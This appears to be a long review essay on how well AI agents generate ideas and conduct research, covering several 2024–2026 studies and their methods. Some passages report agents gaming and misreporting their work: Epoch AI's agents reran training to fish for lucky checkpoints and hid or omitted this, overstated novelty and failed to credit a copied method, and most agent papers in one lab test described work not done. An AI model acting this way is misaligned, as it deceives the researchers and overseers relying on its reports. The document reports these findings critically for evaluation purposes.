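The success in the second row, a compound called KIRA6, depended heavily on which cells were tested. It halved the growth of one leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of the non-cancerous control cells took 180. This 18-fold gap is promising, because a drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare healthy ones. But two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 would harm the control cells at doses too low to halve the growth of those lines.

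Co-Scientist was also asked how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Researchers had already discovered that the pieces do this by attaching to the tails of different viruses. Given only brief background, Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. This is the cleanest of the tests because the answer was already known but unpublished. But it's a single question, and the people who wrote it knew the answer, so the wording may have helped.

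These successes show that Co-Scientist can produce ideas worth testing and that some hold up in cells, but not how often its ideas are right, because people selected which ones to test. For the first row of the table, oncologists read 30 top-ranked suggestions and picked five. They deserve part of the credit for the three that succeeded, and we don't know how the other 25 would have done. Even if the five had been chosen at random, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

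The cell experiments also do not guarantee any benefit to patients, and Gottweis and colleagues describe them as a first check. One of the three drugs, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial in leukaemia patients whose disease had resisted treatment, and Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in the disease.

The system saved effort. For the drug combinations, a clinician spent under an hour writing the request, and experts spent about three hours choosing what to test. To find out whether the tournament improved the choice, a laboratory would also have to test some low-ranked candidates, as well as drugs that the oncologists had picked without the system.

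## Carrying the proposals out: what held up when ideas and experiments were run

The laboratories that worked with Google's Co-Scientist tested only candidates that experts had picked. Measuring how good a model's ideas are on average requires carrying out a random sample of them and a sample of human ideas for comparison. Three researchers at Stanford University did this in two linked studies of natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

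### Rating the ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 NLP researchers $300 each to propose a new prompting technique, a way of instructing a language model to get better answers. The participants chose among seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving mathematics, and spent 5.5 hours on average. The team matched each human idea with one on the same topic from an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 were clearly distinct. It then ranked these in a tournament that it judged itself.

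A model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide where the ideas came from. In a small test, experts who tried to guess the source were right half the time. Then 79 researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 10. For novelty, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68, and that difference could be due to chance.

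The agent's ideas were compared with fairly ordinary work by qualified people, not their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

The reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another. When half of them sorted the best quarter of the ideas from the worst quarter, the other half's scores matched that sorting 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of conference papers about language models reached 71.9%, probably because they could see results. A reviewer's overall score for an idea was also almost unrelated to the feasibility score, so a highly rated idea could still disappoint when carried out.

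### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 other researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. The researchers named the topics they knew, and each received a randomly assigned idea without being told its source. They worked for 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the test data, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the sources, rated the papers and the code.

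| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up behind on all four, but this could be due to chance, since none of the final differences is significant when each project is counted once. Some become significant when each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but that overstates the evidence because the four or five reviews of a project all depend on how that project turned out. The study shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

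Part of the fall in the model ideas' scores may be due to chance in the first ratings. The 24 model ideas that the researchers carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all the model's ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas they carried out had scored 4.83, while all the human ideas averaged 5.10. If these differences were only noise, the model's ideas really lost about 1.1 points more than the human ideas, which would still be a large gap, though smaller than the 1.8 points in the table.

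Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the review form, an overall score of 4 means a paper isn't good enough for a major conference.

### Why the scores fell

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and many assumed it would. One wrote that a model's idea for reducing bias would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that it was entirely possible the method would fail and teach the field nothing. Reviewers who saw results relied on them heavily. They gave a low score to another of the model's ideas, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", because it was hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

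The model was worse than people at proposing projects that could be finished in three months. For instance, it suggested having native speakers of several languages rate a system's answers, which the first reviewers found exciting. The researcher who carried out the project used a model judge instead to save time and money, and the second group of reviewers criticised that choice. Researchers replaced a human evaluation in this way for six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

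The first ratings predicted the second poorly. The correlations between them ranged from −0.32, for the excitement of the model's ideas, to 0.21, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. With 19 or 24 ideas, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of at least about 0.4 in either direction, so there is no good evidence that exciting ideas did either better or worse. This weakens the case for tests such as Anthropic's *TASTE*, which score a model by whether it shares experts' preferences between proposals.

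Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, so these scores don't describe what current models can do. All the ideas were also about prompting, which is unusually easy to test. The finding about the reviewers depends less on the model, because their ratings predicted the final scores no better for the human ideas than for the model's.

### Running every experiment an agent proposes

Paying people to carry out 43 ideas was slow and expensive. Models can now run small experiments themselves, so Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, had agents attempt everything that six recent models proposed. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Muse Spark 1.3, also a smaller model.

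Each model read seven NLP papers that had come out in August and September 2026, so recently that little follow-up work existed for it to copy. It proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of four copies, in which two copies drafted ideas, a third criticised them and a fourth chose the final five. One run failed because the model's provider refused the requests. The other 83 produced 415 experiments, which went through these steps:

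1. The agent registers a hypothesis, a method, and one measured result with a threshold that it has to pass.
2. The agent states the probability that the result will pass and ranks its five experiments by how worth pursuing they are.
3. A separate agent, which sees neither the forecast nor the rank, writes the code and runs it on a single graphics processor for up to 45 minutes.
4. Software deletes the reported result and runs the code again on a new machine.
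5. Three models audit the experiment and rate its research value from 0 to 3.

An experiment counted as sound if most of the auditors found it valid and faithful to its plan, and as valuable if their median rating was at least 2. It counted as new if neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol found close earlier work in a literature search. In a later review, three models also judged whether it went beyond the original paper in a way that few, if any, of ten researchers would have thought of.

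| Stage | Experiments left |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 415 |
| Gave a result when run again | 412 |
| Sound | 369 |
| Sound, valuable and new | 194 |
| Also beyond the paper and not obvious | 73 |

By these labels, most of the experiments were competent, but fewer than one in five passed every test. About two thirds extended the original paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. On a paper about generating text faster, all eight runs of the four larger models began by checking the same argument in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been similarly repetitive two years earlier, when only 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated per topic were distinct.

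On average, about three in five of the larger models' experiments were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for the smaller models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in non-obvious ways. Models working in teams produced slightly more good experiments than models working alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Teamwork also raised the average cost of proposing and running five experiments from about $15 to $24.

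### Forecasts and first choices

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, where lower is better. Kanke compared this with a baseline of 0.240, obtained by using the pass rate from the other six papers as the forecast for every experiment. The agents' score was about a fifth lower, so they could tell to some extent which experiments would pass.

However, the agents' research didn't measurably improve their forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the five registrations forecast about equally well. The agent's score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a score of 0.179, lower than the agents' own. Kanke points out that the design may explain part of this. Each registration had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so anyone who read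 it had most of the relevant facts.

The scores of individual models are harder to compare because each model set its own thresholds. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 0.120, but only 20% of its experiments passed, and giving each of them a 20% chance would have scored 0.16. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251, and 29% of its experiments passed. That is worse than the 0.21 it would have scored by giving each experiment a 29% chance. At least part of the shortfall comes from overconfidence, since its stated probabilities were higher on average than its pass rate.

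The results for the rankings were similar. The experiment an agent ranked first was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of runs, against 20% for a random pick from five. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the favourite almost as often. The top-ranked experiment was ahead by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 points behind to 15 ahead. In 47% of runs the two were the same experiment. If a laboratory could run only one of the five, it might do just as well to choose the one the agent wrote down first as the one it ranked first.

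The agents tended to write obvious experiments first. Of the experiments they wrote first, 61% matched an idea on a list of obvious follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The agents also preferred experiments that were likely to pass. Their first choices passed 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices. An experiment that everyone expects to pass changes few minds when it does, so this preference is questionable when only a few experiments can be run. But the agents knew that all five would run however they ranked them, and they might choose more carefully if they could run only one.

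### Why a pass can teach little

Whether a result passes depends on where the agent set the threshold. Four runs tested the same hypothesis, that a text-generating model's own errors damage its output more than random errors of equal size. The reviewing models judged that all four results supported it. Three of the agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and their results passed, but the fourth had set it at 8 and its result failed.

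Whether an experiment passes also depends on how strict its rule is. If a method improves accuracy by 6 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10, the estimate passes a threshold of 5. The same result fails if the agent committed in advance to the lower end of the interval exceeding 5. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol mostly used the stricter rule, and 25% of their sound experiments passed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely used it, and 52% of theirs passed. Ranking models by pass rate would therefore favour those with more lenient tests. An agent could even get a near-perfect Brier score by registering only thresholds that it was certain to pass.

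It is more useful to ask whether an experiment's result should change what a reader believes about the hypothesis. In the later review, Kanke counted an experiment as informative if at least two of the three models classified its result as evidence for the hypothesis, evidence against it, or mixed evidence. Half of the 234 sound experiments that failed their threshold were informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. A fifth of the 135 that passed were inconclusive.

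GPT-6 Luna's experiments were labeled sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only 38% of them were informative, compared with 74% of Sol's. Luna's experiments ran as planned but often didn't settle the question they were designed to answer.

### What model-made labels leave uncertain

Models supplied every label in Kanke's study. They did reasonably well in a small check, in which another model hid a defect in a copy of each of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors caught eight of the ten defects and raised no false alarms about the originals. But deciding whether an experiment was worth running is harder than finding a fault in it, and nobody checked the models' ratings of research value against a person's.

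The models also disagreed with one another, particularly about novelty. Claude Opus 5.5 found close earlier work for 28 of the 415 experiments and GPT-6.1 Sol found it for 117, and their agreement was poor after correcting for chance (kappa 0.27). Pairs of auditors agreed moderately on research value but less on whether an experiment had followed its plan (kappa 0.09 to 0.32).

Preferences that models share are a more serious problem than disagreement, because a majority vote can't remove them. The agents' rankings agreed more with those of models from the same company than with those of other models, and both agents and auditors ranked obvious follow-ups higher. The 38% match between the agents' first choices and the auditors' favourites may therefore partly reflect preferences that language models share. The auditors had also seen the results before they rated an experiment's value, so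 they could have overrated ideas that succeeded. In other tests, models approve too many unsound research plans, so 194 may be too high.

Human proposals would help with all of this even more than human labels would. Nobody asked doctoral students to propose experiments based on the same seven papers, so we can't say whether 194 good experiments out of 415 is impressive or mediocre.

### Experts and models on the same problems

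Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe did recruit people for comparison. In *TasteVal*, 24 experts and 20 language models worked on eight problems in AI development. The problems are secret so that future models can't train on them, but the team published a similar one that it didn't use. The task is to pick a tenth of a large collection of web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on that tenth predicts good-quality text as well as possible.

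The expert or model under test describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carries it out for everyone and reports back, so programming skill has little effect on the score. Everyone gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. The final score comes from data that neither the experts nor the models have seen, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the research.

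The main measure is how much computing time a model saves. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came next with 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts.

Opus 5.5's lead in final results was smaller. After the full 40 hours, its improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was 14% larger than that of the best experts. The two figures are compatible because progress slows down. An expert may need many hours to make the last small improvement, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score much sooner. The choice of measure also affects how fast models seem to be improving. The leading models' computing-time multiplier has doubled about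 every three months since December 2025, while the measure based on final results has doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

The terms of the comparison mostly favored the experts. For each problem, the team took the best attempt by any expert but averaged each model's six attempts. An expert's attempt cost about $9,100, including salary, while one by Opus 5.5 cost about $280. But the experts weren't allowed to use AI to plan their experiments or interpret the results, though many of them would at work.

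The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

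A model classified 540 final solutions for originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so this lack isn't specific to the models. Most of the experts' solutions (72%) combined known methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% changed the structure of some component. Forty hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent a new component.

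A larger reservation is that the researcher could see a reliable score after every attempt, which open-ended research rarely offers. When the team hid the scores and the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison could still see their scores. Even so, it is a reason for caution in applying the headline figure to fields without an agreed measure of success.

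### Predicting which idea will do better

A laboratory with hundreds of candidate ideas could run fewer of them if it could predict which ones will work. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of published methods from public leaderboards, which list different methods' scores on the same test. A model reads the goal and descriptions of both methods, without names, dates or results, and predicts which one scored higher. It sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times.

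| Model | Language tasks (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to give reasons first | 71.4% | 49.1% |

Qwen3-8B is small enough for a university to afford to train, yet it beat GPT-5 by 16 points on language tasks. Results were much weaker in other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry. Mule and colleagues give 25% as the score for guessing, which is right for a model that guesses afresh each time it sees a pair. A model that picks a method at random and sticks with it when the order changes would score 50%. Training made the small models much more consistent, so their scores of 46% to 49% outside language tasks may reflect consistency much more than judgement. The pairs in these other fields were also harder, because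 some of the methods had nearly equal scores.

Even on language tasks, the model may have learned a shortcut, which is to pick the newer method. Newer methods usually beat older ones on a leaderboard, and the techniques mentioned in a description can reveal a method's age. On the pairs with the widest gaps, nearly all the trained models did better when the newer method had won. The version in the table's last row often generated explanations that called one method "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. This shortcut would not help a laboratory choose between two ideas from the same week.

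The pairs also differ from a real shortlist because every method had worked well enough for someone to publish its score. The test therefore can't show whether a model would identify an idea that fails completely. GPT-5 may have been trained on many of the papers. Mule and colleagues did not ask people to judge the pairs, so there is no expert score to compare with the 77%.

Predicting the size of a result is a stricter test than naming a winner. Sherburn and Jaffe asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from *TasteVal*, showing them the earlier experiments from the same attempt each time. Always predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between experiments. Random variation between identical runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models closed about half the gap between these two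 errors.

Models can predict the results of experiments better when they are given the results of many similar ones. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered records of 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much other changes would help. Across five settings, the average correlation between the predicted and true order of the changes, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.51 without any records to 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings also helped, but less.

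In one setting, the team tested 13 language models. The weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest model without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, but giving it the records at low effort increased the correlation to 0.89.

These records also improved decisions. When the model chose three of 16 changes to test, records from the same setting reduced the loss from missing the best change by an average of 58%. By contrast, reading papers and code made no measurable difference to the forecasts of Kanke's agents, although the two studies set quite different tasks. Records of earlier experiments in the same setting will be scarce for most open-ended questions. Wang and colleagues supplied between 34 and 536 such experiments, whereas a single trial of a water programme can take years.

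## Whole research questions: agents graded by the authors of unpublished papers

Besides choosing and running experiments, a researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question, notice when an approach is failing, and judge when a result is worth publishing. The agents in Kanke's *RTASTE* proposed only small experiments, and the models in *TasteVal* had a fixed score to improve, so neither study tested these abilities fully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a whole research question and six days to answer it.

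The team calls its method shadow evaluation. It starts with a paper that its authors have finished but not made public. They state its main question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then works on the question and writes its own paper, and the authors grade it as if reviewing for a conference.

Using unpublished findings avoids contamination, and having each paper's authors grade the result avoids some of the noise of ordinary peer review. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

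Developers can exploit this noise when they submit AI-written papers for blind review. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to mention the rejected ones. By contrast, a shadow evaluation uses a fixed set of papers, and its graders have spent months on the same question.

Both agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 running on OpenClaw, general-purpose software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. Each had a computer, web access, rented graphics processors and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. One copy acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper, and the agents could also consult three outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues extended the original five-day deadline by a day because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer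 rated "Weak Reject" and had listed what they would do with more time. The team also fixed a software fault and asked for more readable rewrites, but gave no scientific help.

### Personas of language models

The first question came from researchers including David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute. They asked whether a persona, a stable pattern of behaviour in a model, can be treated as a position in a "trait space". They also asked whether a researcher can move a model through that space by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual alternative, activation steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal signals while it runs.

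The agent fine-tuned several models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. It subtracted each model's original weights from its new ones to get a direction for each trait. Two training runs for the same trait gave more similar directions than runs for different traits. But when the agent gave a rival steering method an equal training budget, the results overturned the agent's main claim. The agent spent nine hours of the extra day testing a new method, which also failed.

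Africa rated the paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject". The agent had measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if little else about it has changed, so this measure is close to circular. The five traits also seemed hand-picked, and the results did not hold when the agent extended the set to ten. Africa found one result interesting. Other researchers had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

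### Detecting shifts in tabular data

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues supplied a question about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables. A hospital might use such a model to predict outcomes for new patients by giving it the records and known outcomes of past patients, with no further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, accuracy may fall long before the hospital learns the true outcomes. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such a fall but stays silent when the data change harmlessly, for example because a laboratory starts reporting in different units. The alarm also had to exploit a feature specific to this type of model.

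The agent tried several signals from inside the model. When they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that such signals offered no advantage. The agent also proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. According to Nguyen's review, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial shifts in the data but only 0.60 on real ones. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Nguyen rated the paper 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject". Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but called it a "'proof by example' fallacy" to conclude from a few failures that no signal would. Nguyen also pointed out that the confidence alarm closely followed published methods.

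| Criterion | Personas | Tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The agents' engineering was much better than their research. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing folder. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed in advance expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but they did not. The agents' literature search impressed both graders, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own initial ones.

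The agents also reported their experiments honestly and gave up attractive initial claims when the evidence went against them. Copies working for the main agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agents caught every case.

### Five types of failure

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why competent engineering had produced such weak papers. They describe five types of failure.

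The agents misjudged what is publishable. The tabular agent relied mainly on artificial shifts and used data with real-world shifts in only a few final experiments. Both agents also put too much weight on the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They cited its recommendation in their final reports, although the other tools and their own reviewer were much more critical.

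**Responding uncreatively to design flaws.** The personas agent's reviewer asked how a fixed list of words could distinguish a verbose answer from one on a different topic. Africa later made a similar criticism, and the word list was still the main measure in the final paper. The agents usually responded to serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, rather than designing the better experiment they needed. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

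**Backtracking poorly.** The tabular agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never returned to the search for a detector that worked. It could have given the problem to a copy with no record of the failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result, but this doesn't explain why it gave up the search so early.

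**The agents showed poor awareness of their resources.** The personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the tabular agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how much can be done in an hour, and don't take into account that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

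**Drifting from instructions.** Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, and one of them never used it. Over several days an agent has to keep condensing its record of earlier work, and instructions can get lost. The software fault probably made this worse, because it reset the tabular agent's session 14 times and the personas agent's five times. But the personas agent still drifted from its instructions despite having fewer resets.

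The five types overlap. For example, settling on a method after five hours is both poor judgement and a broken instruction. The study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions. The labels are therefore more useful for describing what the agents did than for explaining why they did it.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, the team gave the tabular question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent did better at finding a dataset that had shifted in the real world, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

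### How much two rejections can show

Two cases are little evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that figure were right and the cases were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Even with a true success rate of 78%, both would fail about 5% of the time. The reasons for the rejections are better evidence than their number, because the agents made similar mistakes across two questions and two models.

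The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though Africa said this remark did not belong in a review. Part of that point was a space that researchers could search when designing future personas, and the question given to the agent did not spell this out. A different grader might have been more generous. But the criticism of the word list doesn't depend on preferring another approach. The agents' AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, also raised many of the human graders' objections.

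The study also had no human comparison, since the original authors worked on their papers for months and nobody gave other researchers the same questions and six days. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the agents left money unspent and the graders objected mainly to the agents' choices. This is plausible, but we still don't know how a good doctoral student would have done under the same deadline.

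The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and that they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. The team has published the reviews, and readers can also check the agent's work for the paper that is now public.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a larger test with similar results. Scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories each proposed an unpublished extension of their own work and listed the conditions a follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields including plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. This standard is strict, because a paper fails if it misses one condition.

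More worryingly, 114 of the papers (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The agents in the shadow evaluations may therefore have been unusually honest. The main agent there had instructions to double-check the work of its copies.

### Epoch AI's test with a numerical target

In the shadow evaluations, the agents had no score to show whether they were making progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by the research group Epoch AI in which they did. Each agent had to invent a method of post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The new method had to beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method recently invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own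 earlier mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and could not use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye got a figure of 15% when they compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only the gain that came from the method. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

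Both agents inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. The agents' records show that both knew about this effect. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also overstated how new their methods were, so a person would have to check all of their work before using it.

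Epoch AI also tested newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it didn't mention the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. No agent matched the original result, even when Epoch AI supplied the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are still bottlenecks.

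This is a hard test, because Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had already succeeded. Most human researchers given a fixed amount of computing time to invent a training method would probably not produce anything as good. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage, since Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues did not use it. The misleading write-ups are harder to excuse, because an agent could have honestly reported that its method had failed.

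### Anthropic's automated researchers

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study. Agents worked on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves badly, such as deceiving its users. Each failure had its own test, which measured how often it occurred. The agents proposed changes to a model's training, tried them and used the scores to decide what to try next. They found methods that significantly reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable.

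Anthropic also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, compared with 20% for the researchers. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

The agents' best methods also worked on tests that Anthropic had held back, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had not merely learned to pass particular tests. Lucky reruns like those in Epoch AI's test would be unlikely to pass all these checks.

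The comparison with people is less decisive, because eight hours is very little time for research and the agents gained much of their advantage by testing many ideas one after another. Agents can beat a researcher's first day of work on a problem, but the result doesn't show whether they would beat a team that had worked on it for months. Anthropic also limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. For these, someone had already decided which behaviour was harmful and built a test for it, and those steps are often the hardest part of alignment research.

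*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had a similar design. It asked agents how to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. A method's score was the share of a performance gap that it recovered. If the weaker model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. Anthropic reports that nine agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

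### Does a measurable target explain the difference?

| Task | Did agents have a score to improve? | Standard for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from two unpublished papers | No | A paper good enough for a top conference | Both papers rejected |
| Inventing a training method | Yes | One successful published method | At most 15% of its improvement without having seen it |
| Reducing deception | Yes | Researchers with up to eight hours | 85% of the gap closed, against 20% |

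A score helps an agent with the failures seen in the logs. It shows when an approach isn't working, so the agent needs less judgement to know when to backtrack, and it indicates whether the work is good enough. An agent that is poor at choosing ideas can still succeed by trying many of them, provided each attempt uses few resources and the score is reliable.

But Epoch AI's agents had a score and still failed, so a measurable target can't be the whole explanation. The standards for comparison also differed, and a published breakthrough is much harder to match than a researcher's day of work. Epoch AI required a new method, while Anthropic's agents only had to reduce the failures. The score in Epoch AI's test was also noisy enough for the agents to exploit. None of these studies varied only how measurable the target was, so we can't tell how much of the difference that explains.

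*TasteVal* comes closer, since Claude Opus 5.0 did worse when Sherburn and Jaffe hid its scores, but that drop could be chance. A stronger test would be to give agents two versions of a question like Nguyen's, one with a reliable score for each detector and one without, and have the same experts grade the results.

### Is the gap growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three also worked on the shadow evaluations, so their view isn't independent of that study. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will.

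The gap matters for forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay that accompanied the shadow evaluations, argues that agents will speed up measurable work, such as making models run more efficiently, without causing explosive progress overall. It cites Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If agents do half the work 100 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project is only about twice as fast.

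The argument depends heavily on how much of the work is measurable. If agents could speed up 90% of the work, the project would go about nine times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research.

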